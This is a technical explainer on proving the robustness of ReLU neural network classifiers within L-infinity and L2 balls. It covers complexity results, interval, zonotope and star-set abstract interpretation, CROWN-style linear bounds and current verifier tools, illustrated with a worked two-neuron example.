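# Verifying L-infinity and L2 robustness of neural networks: the tools, what they prove, and how large the proven balls are

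## What a robustness certificate says

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of one particular input. Programs called neural network verifiers search for such proofs. Most work on them concerns image classifiers, where the input is a photograph or a scanned digit and the certificate guarantees that slightly altering its pixels, within the stated distance, doesn't change the label.

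Interest in these proofs grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a network mislabel them. Szegedy and colleagues reported them in image classifiers in 2013. Researchers proposed defences, but stronger attacks broke many of them, as Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) recount in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*. A proof covers every attack within the stated distance, including those nobody has invented yet, which testing against known attacks cannot do.

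### Classifiers, balls and margins

A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses, computes a score for each class, and returns the class with the highest score. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes the network as a chain of affine and activation layers. An affine layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix of weights and adds a fixed vector of biases. An activation layer applies the same function to each number separately, here the ReLU, max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer is affine and produces the scores. A neuron is one of the numbers in an activation layer, and the value that enters its ReLU is its pre-activation.

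The ReLU has two straight pieces, so the whole network is piecewise linear. Once we fix which neurons are on (passing their value along) and which are off (returning zero), every score is an affine function of the input. Verification is difficult because we don't know in advance which neurons will be on.

Two ways of measuring the stated distance are common. The L-infinity ball of radius ε contains all inputs in which no coordinate differs from the centre by more than ε. The L2 ball of radius ρ contains all inputs whose straight-line distance from the centre is at most ρ. In two dimensions these are a square and a disc. For an image, the L-infinity ball allows every pixel to change by ε at once, while the L2 ball allows a large change to one pixel or small changes to many, because the squared changes can add up to at most ρ². Balls of equal radius in the two norms are therefore very different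 sets, and converting between them introduces a factor that grows with the number of coordinates. If coordinates have a natural range, such as 0 to 1 for pixels, the definition can also exclude the part of the ball outside that range.

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. As long as every margin stays positive, the answer cannot change. Writing c for the class at stake and f_i(x) for the score of class i, the verification problem is:

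minimise f_c(x) − f_i(x) over every x in the ball and every rival class i.

If the minimum is positive, the network is robust on that ball. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) explicitly notes that only the minimum's sign matters for a yes-or-no answer. A minimum of exactly zero means two classes tie, and the cautious convention counts a tie as a failure.

### A network small enough to follow by hand

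Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2).

The score of class A is always 1.2, and the score of class B is h1 + h2. The centre is (0, 0), where both hidden neurons return zero and class A wins by 1.2. Everywhere else the margin is 1.2 − h1 − h2. The plane splits into four regions, one for each combination of neurons that are on:

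| Where | Neurons on | Margin of A over B |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 > 0 | both | 1.2 − 2·x1 |
| x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | h1 only | 1.2 − x1 − x2 |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 > 0 | h2 only | 1.2 − x1 + x2 |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | neither | 1.2 |

A verifier usually begins by computing pre-activation bounds, which are a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the value entering each ReLU, valid over the whole ball. Weng and colleagues use these to sort neurons into those that are always on (l ≥ 0), those that are always off (u ≤ 0), and those that could be either (l < 0 < u), which are called unstable. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 range from −2ε to 2ε on the L-infinity ball around (0, 0), and from −√2·ρ to √2·ρ on the L2 ball. Both neurons are therefore unstable however small the ball, because the example was chosen so that both pre-activations are exactly zero at the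 centre. At a typical input to a trained network, the pre-activations are not exactly zero, so every neuron is stable on a small enough ball.

Testing points one at a time cannot prove that the network predicts class A throughout the ball, because the ball contains infinitely many points. At (0.3, 0.1), for example, the hidden values are 0.4 and 0.2 and the margin is 0.6, so the network still predicts class A there.

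### Proven, refuted or undecided

A verifier can prove that the network is robust on the ball or find a counterexample, which is an input inside the ball that the network classifies differently from the centre. If it does neither, it returns "unknown".

The third answer exists because most verifiers compute only a lower bound on the smallest margin. They typically get this bound from a relaxation, an easier set or problem that contains the true one, so whatever holds for the relaxation also holds for the network. Suppose the true minimum is 0.3. A lower bound of 0.1 completes the proof. A lower bound of −0.2 is also correct, but it neither proves robustness nor gives evidence of a counterexample. The verifier then has to tighten the bound or look for a counterexample directly, usually with a PGD (projected gradient descent) attack, which takes repeated gradient steps towards a smaller margin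 and pulls the input back whenever it leaves the ball.

A verifier is sound if every property it declares proven is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. Soundness and completeness are independent. For example, a program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. A program that declares a network robust whenever an attack fails is unsound, even though it always gives a definite answer.

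Completeness also depends on giving the verifier enough time to finish. De Palma and colleagues point out that modern verifiers routinely impose timeouts on large models, which makes a complete method incomplete in practice. In the yearly verification competition, a problem instance consists of a network, a property and a timeout, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). When two tools disagree on an instance, the organisers put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation. This is sensible because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, although rounding errors complicate borderline cases. There is no such quick test for a claim of robustness, because it covers infinitely many inputs.

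### From a yes or no to a radius

The robust radius is the distance from an input to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. It depends only on the network, the centre and the norm. A verifier's proof on a ball of radius r shows that the robust radius is at least r, and a counterexample found by an attack at distance s shows that it is at most s. In the running example, the point (1, 0) gives h1 = h2 = 1 and a margin of −0.8, so the network classifies it as B. The point lies at distance 1 from the centre in both norms, so neither robust radius can exceed 1. Finding the exact values requires searching the four regions.

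The certified radius is the largest radius at which a given method proves robustness. For a sound method, it never exceeds the robust radius, but it can be much smaller. A small certified radius may mean that the network is fragile or only that the method is weak, and the distance to the nearest known counterexample helps distinguish the two. On small networks where an exact solver could compute the robust radius, Weng and colleagues found that their fast bounds were two to three times smaller than it, but took less than a ten-thousandth of the solver's running time.

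Since a verifier answers questions about one radius at a time, getting a radius out of it takes a search. Bisection does this in a few calls:

1. Start with a lower value at which robustness holds (zero will do) and an upper value at which an attack has found a counterexample.
2. Run the verifier on the ball whose radius lies halfway between them.
3. If it returns a proof, raise the lower value to that radius. Otherwise bring the upper value down to it.
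4. Repeat until the gap is small enough.

Each call halves the gap, so ten calls shrink it by a factor of 1,024. The method works because robustness on one ball implies robustness on every smaller ball with the same centre. With a complete verifier that never times out, the two values converge to the robust radius. With an incomplete one, "unknown" counts as a failure in step 3, so the upper value limits only the radius the search has proved, and the robust radius may be larger. An incomplete verifier may also fail at one radius but succeed at a slightly larger one, so bisection can end at a smaller radius than the verifier could prove. The lower value is still a valid certificate.

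A radius describes a single input, so to describe a whole network, most papers fix one radius and report verified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at that radius. Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, and the verifier proves 60 of those robust, finds counterexamples for 20 and leaves 10 undecided. Verified accuracy is 60%, and the true share of images that are both correctly classified and robust is between 60% and 70%.

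Verified accuracy counts only correctly classified inputs because a certificate guarantees only that the network's answer stays constant. A network that reads a 7 as a 1 can be provably robust on that input, and a network that gives every image the same label has an infinite robust radius everywhere. Verified accuracy does not measure how far a certified radius is above or below the chosen radius. At a fixed radius of 0.03, an input with a certified radius of 0.029 does not count, and one with a certified radius of 0.3 counts the same as one that barely passes.

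### Why exact answers are expensive

If the pattern of on and off neurons is fixed, minimising the margin over an L-infinity ball is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. But the number of patterns can double with each unstable neuron. The running example has four patterns, while a network with thirty unstable neurons can have up to about a billion.

A clever algorithm can avoid many of these cases, but probably not always. In 2017 Katz and colleagues, in the paper that introduced the solver Reluplex, argued that deciding whether the ball contains a counterexample is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" has a short piece of evidence that can be checked in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, because a polynomial-time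 algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. Few computer scientists expect such an algorithm to exist.

The proof encodes 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem, in a neural network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "X1 or not X2 or X3". Each variable becomes an input, 1 for true and 0 for false. The example clause becomes the neuron ReLU(1 − x1 − (1 − x2) − x3), which returns 0 if the choice satisfies the clause and 1 if it does not. Because network inputs can also take values such as 0.4, which are neither true nor false, Katz and colleagues added a small subnetwork meant to force each input close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that it allows every value in between. An extended version of the original paper fixed this, and Sälzer and Lange gave their own fix,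 based on ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½). This expression is the distance of x from ½, so between 0 and 1 it reaches its maximum only at the two ends.

Their simplified construction needs a single hidden layer. The network adds up these distances over all n variables and subtracts the outputs of the clause neurons. The total can reach n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause neuron returns zero, which means the formula has a solution. In the corresponding robustness question, the total is class B's score, and class A has the constant score n/2, like the 1.2 in the running example. The ball is centred at (½, …, ½) with ε = ½. Class A wins at the centre, and its margin falls to zero somewhere in the ball exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast complete verifier could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

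Sälzer and Lange also closed a gap in the other half of the proof, the part showing that the problem is in NP. The original argument was to guess a counterexample and check it, but nobody had shown that, whenever counterexamples exist, at least one has a short enough description. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which neurons are on, then use a linear program to check whether a counterexample exists for that pattern. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, applied the same reasoning to classification robustness on L-infinity balls and noted that the proof does not carry over to L2 balls, because their boundary is not linear.

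Later work removed most of the obvious escape routes:

- **Other balls.** Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved hardness for networks with one hidden layer and one output, whatever the input set, provided it contains an open set. Every ball of positive radius does, including L2 balls.
- **Narrow networks.** Four neurons per layer are enough for NP-completeness if the depth may grow, as Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks*.
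- **Few inputs.** This helps, but only up to a point. With two inputs, 1,000 neurons in one hidden layer cut the plane into at most 500,501 linear regions, which a computer can simply enumerate. In general the count grows roughly as the layer width raised to the power of (hidden layers × inputs). Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, showed that no algorithm does fundamentally better in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time.

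Even an approximate radius may be hard to compute. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the robust radius, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons that factor is about 9. The theorem concerns the L1 ball, which limits the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates, though people often cite it as if it covered every norm. The proof encodes the problem of covering a collection of elements with as few sets as possible. Each set becomes an input, and switching an input from 0 to 1 selects that set, so the L1 distance equals the number of sets selected. The L-infinity distance is 1 whether one input switches or all of them do, so the proof does not extend to L-infinity balls.

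### What hardness means for one network

All these theorems concern the worst case over an infinite family of networks. Unless P = NP, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on every network, so a sound verifier that always finishes in polynomial time must leave at least one robust network unproven. These results don't identify the hard networks, and a particular trained network may be easy to verify.

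The hard cases for exact ReLU verification do not depend on exact coincidences among the weights that training would never produce. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) studies networks chosen by an adversary, with independent Gaussian noise then added to every weight and bias. The weights lie between −1 and 1, and the noise level is 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. A sound and complete verifier with polynomial expected running time on every such network would give fast randomised algorithms for all of NP. Soltanalian notes that the theorem does not show typical trained networks to be hard to verify.

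For a given network and ball, the number of unstable neurons is a better guide to how hard verification will be than any of these theorems. Stable neurons behave as affine functions over the whole ball, so they need no case analysis, and Sälzer and Lange note that the problem becomes polynomial once the number of truly piecewise neurons is bounded by a constant. A small ball, or training that keeps neurons stable, can therefore make a network easy to verify when another of the same size is impractical to verify. De Palma and colleagues obtained useful proofs and counterexamples on networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs that had been trained for certification, but many of their queries on networks of that size timed out and were left undecided.

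## Abstract interpretation with intervals, zonotopes and star sets

Abstract interpretation replaces the infinitely many inputs in a ball with a single set that a computer can store, then pushes that set through the network layer by layer. Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed the idea in the 1970s for analysing ordinary programs, and Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018), in *AI2*, applied it to image classifiers. The procedure has three steps:

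1. Choose a set that contains the whole ball and has a short description, such as a box.
2. For each layer, compute a new set that contains every output the layer can produce from the current one.
3. Check that the margin is positive everywhere in the last set.

The last set contains all the true outputs and possibly other points. A positive margin throughout the set therefore proves robustness, but a negative margin somewhere in it may come from a point that no input produces. The number of such points depends mostly on the kind of set.

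### Intervals

The simplest choice is one interval [l, u] per neuron. For an affine neuron with weights w_j and bias b, the lower limit combines each positive weight with the lower limit of its input and each negative weight with the upper limit:

new l = b + (sum of w_j·l_j over positive w_j) + (sum of w_j·u_j over negative w_j)

The upper limit swaps l_j and u_j. A ReLU turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024) note in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* that this takes only about two operations for each operation in the network.

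In the running example, x1 and x2 both lie in [−ε, ε]. Both pre-activations then lie in [−2ε, 2ε], both hidden values in [0, 2ε], and h1 + h2 in [0, 4ε]. Class A's score is 1.2, so the margin is at least 1.2 − 4ε. This bound is positive for ε below 0.3, so the certified radius is 0.3.

The bound of 4ε is too high because h1 reaches 2ε only when x2 = ε, and h2 reaches 2ε only when x2 = −ε. Intervals don't capture the fact that both neurons depend on the same x2. The same error occurs without the ReLUs. The sum is then (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which never exceeds 2ε, but interval analysis still returns 4ε.

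Interval bounds get looser with depth. Suppose two consecutive affine layers have weight matrices W1 and W2, and the vector r contains the half-widths of the input intervals. The true half-widths of the outputs are |W2·W1|·r, where the bars denote the absolute value of each entry. Interval analysis returns |W2|·|W1|·r, in which positive and negative weights can no longer cancel, and each further layer loses more cancellation. Intervals therefore tend to be useless on deep networks unless training has kept the bounds small.

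### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of shared dependence. It writes every neuron as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols e_1, …, e_m, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1:

value of neuron i = c_i + g_i1·e_1 + … + g_im·e_m

The neurons share the symbols, so changing e_2 changes every neuron that depends on it. A neuron's range is c_i plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. An L-infinity ball is exactly a zonotope, with one symbol per input and coefficient ε. An L2 ball with more than one input isn't a zonotope, because its boundary is curved, so the verifier must first enclose it in a larger zonotope.

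Affine layers lose no precision. If c is the vector of centres and G the matrix of coefficients, the layer maps them to W·c + b and W·G, and the new zonotope is exactly the image of the old one. Stable ReLUs are also exact, because the neuron either keeps its expression or becomes zero.

For an unstable ReLU, AI2 cut the zonotope at zero, applied the right case to each piece, and enclosed the two results in one new zonotope. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, found this slow and imprecise and replaced it with the rule in their verifier DeepZ. They enclose the graph of the ReLU between two parallel lines of slope λ. For slopes up to u/(u − l), the area between the lines is (1 − λ)·u·(u − l), which shrinks as λ grows. For steeper slopes it is λ·(−l)·(u − l), which grows. The smallest area is therefore at λ = u/(u − l), and the output for pre-activation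 z becomes

h = λ·z + μ + μ·e_new, with μ = −u·l / (2(u − l)).

The new symbol e_new covers the gap between the two lines, which has height 2μ. For a fixed width u − l, the gap is tallest when zero is in the middle of the interval, where its height is (u − l)/4, and it vanishes as zero approaches either end.

Both neurons in the running example are in that worst position. Here x1 = ε·e_1 and x2 = ε·e_2, so l = −2ε, u = 2ε, λ = ½ and μ = ε/2. The rule gives

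h1 = ½(ε·e_1 + ε·e_2) + ε/2 + (ε/2)·e_3

h2 = ½(ε·e_1 − ε·e_2) + ε/2 + (ε/2)·e_4.

In the sum, e_2 cancels:

h1 + h2 = ε + ε·e_1 + (ε/2)·e_3 + (ε/2)·e_4.

The largest possible value is 3ε, so the certified radius rises from 0.3 to 0.4.

A verifier benefits from such cancellation at the output only if it subtracts the two scores before computing ranges. Lemesle and colleagues give an example with outputs y0 = 3·e_0 + 2·e_1 − 2 and y1 = e_0 + 2·e_1. Their separate ranges, [−7, 3] and [−3, 3], overlap, so they don't establish which output is larger, but the difference y0 − y1 = 2·e_0 − 2 is never above zero. Their tool PyRAT adds the subtraction to the network as one more affine layer.

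A zonotope can give looser bounds than intervals. The expression for h1 above ranges over [−ε, 2ε], while the interval rule gives [0, 2ε] because a ReLU can't return a negative number. PyRAT therefore runs intervals alongside its other sets and intersects the results.

### What AI2 and DeepZ verified

Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on networks for MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Every pixel brighter than 1 − δ could be independently brightened to any value up to 1. The resulting set of images is a box, but not an L-infinity ball. Ten images and six values of δ gave 60 properties to prove per network. On the largest fully connected MNIST network, with nine layers of 200 neurons, intervals proved 11 properties and zonotopes proved 43. Letting AI2 use up to 64 zonotopes at once raised the count to 45. The complete solver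 Reluplex proved none within an hour per property. General polyhedra, which are more precise than zonotopes, took several days even on the smallest networks.

DeepZ handled actual L-infinity balls on larger networks. On an MNIST network with 610 hidden neurons, Singh and colleagues found it as precise as Fast-Lin, Weng and colleagues' method, and up to 2.5 times faster, while AI2 was slower and less precise. On a convolutional MNIST network with 88,500 hidden units, DeepZ proved 97% of the properties at ε = 0.1, in 133 seconds on average. On a CIFAR-10 network with 62,464 units, it proved 50% at ε = 0.006. These large networks had been trained with DiffAI, which makes networks easy to certify with sets of this kind, so the percentages don't indicate how DeepZ would perform on ordinary networks of the same size. DeepZ later became part of ERAN, ETH Zurich's collection of verifiers.

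### Star sets

Zonotopes are always symmetric about their centre, while the output of a ReLU layer usually isn't. Star sets drop that restriction. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define a star as all points

c + α_1·v_1 + … + α_m·v_m for which P·α ≤ q,

where c is the centre, the v_j are basis vectors, and P·α ≤ q is a list of linear constraints on the coefficients α. A zonotope is the special case in which the constraints say only that every α_j lies between −1 and 1.

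An affine layer transforms a star's centre and basis vectors, just as it does a zonotope's, and leaves the constraints unchanged. We can also cut a star exactly, keeping only the part on one side of a plane, by adding one row to the constraints, as *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (2023) explains. This doesn't work for zonotopes, because the part that remains after a cut is generally not a zonotope.

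Exact star analysis uses this at every unstable neuron:

1. Make one copy of the star with the added constraint that the pre-activation is at least zero. The neuron is on, so nothing else changes.
2. Make a second copy with the constraint that the pre-activation is at most zero. The neuron is off, so set its entry in the centre and in every basis vector to zero.
3. Discard any copy whose constraints no α can satisfy, and continue with the rest.

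In the running example, the star starts with x1 = α_1 and x2 = α_2, both between −ε and ε. Splitting at h1 and then at h2 gives four stars, one for each row of the table of regions in the first section. In the star with both neurons on, h1 + h2 = 2·α_1, which is at most 2ε. The sum also reaches 2ε in the two stars with one neuron on, at the corners of the square, and it is zero in the last star. The margin is therefore positive exactly when ε is below 0.6, so the robust radius is 0.6. The interval bound proved robustness up to half of this radius, and the zonotope bound up to two thirds.

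Because the α identify the same input at every layer, an exact analysis that finds a violation can also describe every input that causes it. At ε = 0.7, the star with both neurons on gives a region where the network fails to return class A, consisting of all points with x1 between 0.6 and 0.7 and |x2| ≤ x1.

An approximate version never splits. It gives each unstable neuron a new coefficient for its output h and three constraints: h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). Together they describe the smallest triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU. Its top edge is the upper line of the DeepZ rule, so in the running example the bound is still 3ε and the certified radius is still 0.4. The triangle removes the impossible values below the graph that DeepZ allows. This makes no difference here, because class B's score only adds hidden values, but it matters when a later layer gives some of them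 negative weights.

The effect was large on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks with five inputs that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The paper *NNV* (2020) compared several methods on two safety properties, each of which concerns a box of inputs. The first of them, property 3, gave these results:

| Method | Proven | Counterexample | Unknown | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | 2 | 0 | 43 | 3 |
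| Approximate star | 29 | 0 | 16 | 52 |
| Exact star | 42 | 3 | 0 | 1,371 |
| Reluplex | 42 | 3 | 0 | 28,454 |

Exact stars were about 20 times faster than Reluplex. But ReluVal, which bounds the network with symbolic intervals and repeatedly bisects the input box, settled all 45 cases in 416 seconds. Bisection is fast with only five inputs. An image has hundreds or thousands, and bisecting each of them even once would produce too many boxes to check.

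### Where precision goes and what it costs

Zonotopes and approximate stars represent affine layers exactly, so all their error enters at unstable neurons. Part of this error comes from relaxing those neurons one at a time. In the running example, both hidden values equal ε at the point (ε, 0), but the triangles allow both to be 1.5ε at once. Verifiers can remove some of this error by relaxing several neurons of a layer jointly. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) credits this extension to Singh and colleagues.

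The error also compounds across layers. Each gap left by one layer widens the pre-activation bounds in the next, which can turn stable neurons into unstable ones and create new gaps. A method that works well at one radius can therefore fail completely at a slightly larger one.

Unstable ReLUs also make zonotope analysis slower, because each one adds a noise symbol. Passing a zonotope with m noise symbols through an affine layer means multiplying the weight matrix by m coefficient columns and one centre, which takes as much work as running the layer on m + 1 inputs. For an MNIST image, the analysis starts with 784 symbols, one per pixel. If a network has L layers of equal width and a constant share of the neurons is unstable, the number of symbols grows in proportion to L and the total work grows roughly with L². The work for interval analysis grows only in proportion to L. On an MNIST network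 with 34,688 hidden units, DeepZ's average running time rose from 5 seconds at ε = 0.1 to 17 seconds at ε = 0.3, because more neurons became unstable at the larger radius.

One remedy is to merge noise symbols once there are too many. Lemesle and colleagues do this in PyRAT, and the merged set still contains the original one. Merging loses information about how neurons depend on each other, and merging everything would lead back to intervals. Sets with curved boundaries fit the activation function more closely. But Ladner and Althoff, in *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis*, warn that nonlinear approximations quickly become infeasible in deep networks. They propose a method that automatically balances precision against running time.

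Finding a star's range requires solving linear programs, which takes more computation than the sum of absolute values that gives a zonotope's range. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) describes the difference as large. Exact analysis can also need a separate star for each pattern of on and off neurons. Many processors can share this work because the stars are independent, but the number of patterns soon becomes too large for them. Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) write in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* that theoretically complete tools can run for days without a result, even on small networks.

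### The tools in use today

Five current verifiers rely mainly on these sets. The table draws on the tools' papers and the teams' own descriptions in the 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues.

| Tool | Sets | Layers | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | Intervals; plain, constrained and hybrid zonotopes | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, transformer; ReLU, sigmoid, softmax and others | Yes on ReLU networks, with branch and bound |
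| CORA | Zonotopes | Affine layers; any activation that acts on each neuron separately | No claim in the competition report |
| NNV | Mainly stars; also zonotopes and polyhedra | Fully connected, convolutional, pooling, recurrent, graph; ReLU, leaky ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and others | Only in exact star mode, for piecewise linear networks |
| n2v | Stars, zonotopes, boxes | PyTorch networks; the report gives no list of layers | Only in exact mode |
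| nnenum | Stars and zonotopes | Affine layers including convolutions, ReLU, some residual connections | Yes on ReLU networks |

**PyRAT**, from the French research institute CEA-List, uses constrained zonotopes that add the conditions h ≥ z and h ≥ 0 to the DeepZ rule, which gives the same triangle as an approximate star. To avoid solving a linear program for every bound, Lemesle and colleagues move each constraint into the objective with a non-negative multiplier. Every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, so the tool can improve the multipliers by gradient ascent and stop at any step. Hybrid zonotopes add symbols that can only be −1 or 1. These represent ReLUs exactly, but computing a bound then requires mixed-integer programming, which so far works only for small networks. PyRAT handles max pooling with the identity max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, so that the ReLU rules apply.

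**NNV**, from Vanderbilt University, is written in MATLAB. In the competition it first samples inputs in search of a counterexample, then tries approximate stars of increasing precision, and runs the exact analysis last, if the network is small enough. Its newest version also has a probabilistic mode for networks, including very large ones, that these methods cannot handle. This mode samples inputs and uses conformal inference, a statistical method, to calculate how likely an output is to fall inside a predicted region. Its results do not prove that no counterexample exists. **n2v**, the same group's Python successor to NNV, offers the same choice of exact, approximate and probabilistic analysis.

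**nnenum**, from Stony Brook University, tries sets that need little computation before those that need more. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes it as combining three types of zonotopes with triangle relaxations and parallel splitting. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), also lists simple linear bounds in the style of DeepPoly. Urban and Miné's survey *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that nnenum verified all the ACAS Xu benchmarks in under ten minutes on a laptop.

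**CORA**, from the Technical University of Munich, uses plain zonotopes because they need only matrix operations, which a graphics card can run on many subproblems at once. It compensates for their loose bounds by shrinking the input set. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) observe in *Out of the Shadows* that the input and output of a zonotope analysis share the same noise symbols, so a condition on the output translates directly into one on the input. The tool can therefore discard every input that the first pass has shown to be safe and repeat the analysis on the rest.

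In the running example, this refinement certifies a radius of 0.5 in three passes without any splitting, where a single pass stopped at 0.4. At ε = 0.5 the first zonotope bound is 1.5, which is too high to certify the radius because it exceeds 1.2. The same analysis gives h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1, so a counterexample would need x1 ≥ 0.2. With x1 restricted to between 0.2 and 0.5, the pre-activations range over [−0.3, 1] instead of [−1, 1]. The bound drops to about 1.23, and a counterexample would now need x1 ≥ 0.48. On the remaining box the bound is about 1.02, which is below 1.2 and completes the proof. When refinement alone isn't enough, CORA also splits inputs and neurons.

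## Linear bounds passed backwards through the network

Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly work backwards from the margin, whereas zonotope and star-set methods carry a set forwards from the input ball to the scores. At each layer, the backward methods replace the current expression for the margin with a simpler lower bound, until only a linear function of the input plus a constant remains. The minimum of this function over the input ball has an exact formula and is a lower bound on the margin.

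### Two lines for each unstable neuron

Suppose the pre-activation z of an unstable neuron lies between l and u. Its output h = ReLU(z) then lies between two straight lines:

αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

The upper line connects the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin and stays on or below the graph for every permitted α, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. Stable neurons again need no approximation.

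### Substituting back to the input

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which bounds the margin in four steps:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, plus a constant.
2. Replace each output with one of its two lines. If its weight is positive, use the lower line, because a smaller output makes the margin smaller. If its weight is negative, use the upper line.
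3. The expression now contains that layer's pre-activations, which are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. Insert those sums and collect terms, so that each earlier neuron has one combined weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the combined weights until the expression contains only the inputs.

The result is a list of coefficients a and a constant c such that the margin is at least a·x + c for every x in the ball. Collecting terms in step 3 lets positive and negative contributions from the same neuron cancel, which interval analysis does not allow.

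With x₀ as the centre, the smallest value of a·x + c is:

- on the L-infinity ball, a·x₀ + c − ε·(|a_1| + … + |a_n|)
- on the L2 ball, a·x₀ + c − ρ·√(a_1² + … + a_n²)

In the L-infinity ball, every coordinate can move by ε in whichever direction lowers the function, so moving coordinate i lowers it by up to ε·|a_i|. In the L2 ball, the worst move is a step of length ρ in the direction opposite to a. In both cases, the largest decrease is the radius times the dual norm of a, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries for L-infinity and its ordinary length for L2.

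In the running example the margin is 1.2 − h1 − h2. Both weights are negative, so both neurons get their upper line. With l = −2ε and u = 2ε, that line is z/2 + ε. Adding the two lines gives

h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2ε = x1 + 2ε,

because z1 + z2 = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1. The sum is at most 3ε and the certified radius is 0.4, as with zonotopes. On the L2 ball the pre-activation bounds are ±√2·ρ, and the same steps give h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + √2·ρ ≤ (1 + √2)·ρ. The certified L2 radius is therefore about 0.497. On larger networks these bounds are often weak on L2 balls, where all coordinates share one budget of change that separate intervals for each neuron ignore.

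The lines require l and u for every hidden neuron. In the first hidden layer these are exact, since the pre-activations are linear in the input. For a deeper neuron, CROWN runs the same procedure with that neuron in place of the margin, once for each limit. The amount of computation therefore grows with the square of the depth. Zhang and colleagues give it as proportional to m²n³ for m layers of n neurons, and they certified networks of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. A faster variant takes the hidden layers' limits from interval analysis and makes a single backward pass from the output, but its bounds are looser.

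### Choosing the lower slope

The value of α made no difference in the running example because the bound used the upper line for both neurons. It matters for a neuron with a positive combined weight. Suppose such a neuron has l = −1 and u = 2, and the rest of the expression contains some multiple of z, as it can when other neurons depend on the same inputs. The table gives the lower bounds that different slopes produce for three such expressions.

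| Expression | True minimum | α = 0 | α = ½ | α = ⅔ | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.67 | −1 |
| h − ½z | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.17 | −0.5 |
| h − z | 0 | −2 | −1 | −0.67 | 0 |

Every entry is a valid bound, but the best slope depends on what the rest of the network does with the neuron.

Fast-Lin gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l), which is ⅔ here. These are the parallel lines of the DeepZ rule. Equal slopes reduce computation because the upper and lower bounds on a neuron share one set of coefficients and differ only in their constants. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) uses this version in a protocol that hides the network from the owner of the input and the input from the owner of the network.

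CROWN sets α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. For the neuron in the table that area is 2 − 1.5α, so CROWN uses α = 1. This is only a rule of thumb, because the table's first row shows that the smallest area can give the worst bound. DeepPoly (Singh and colleagues, 2019), a form of abstract interpretation, also chooses its slopes adaptively. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) therefore group it with CROWN, and note that DeepPoly also accounts for its own rounding errors.

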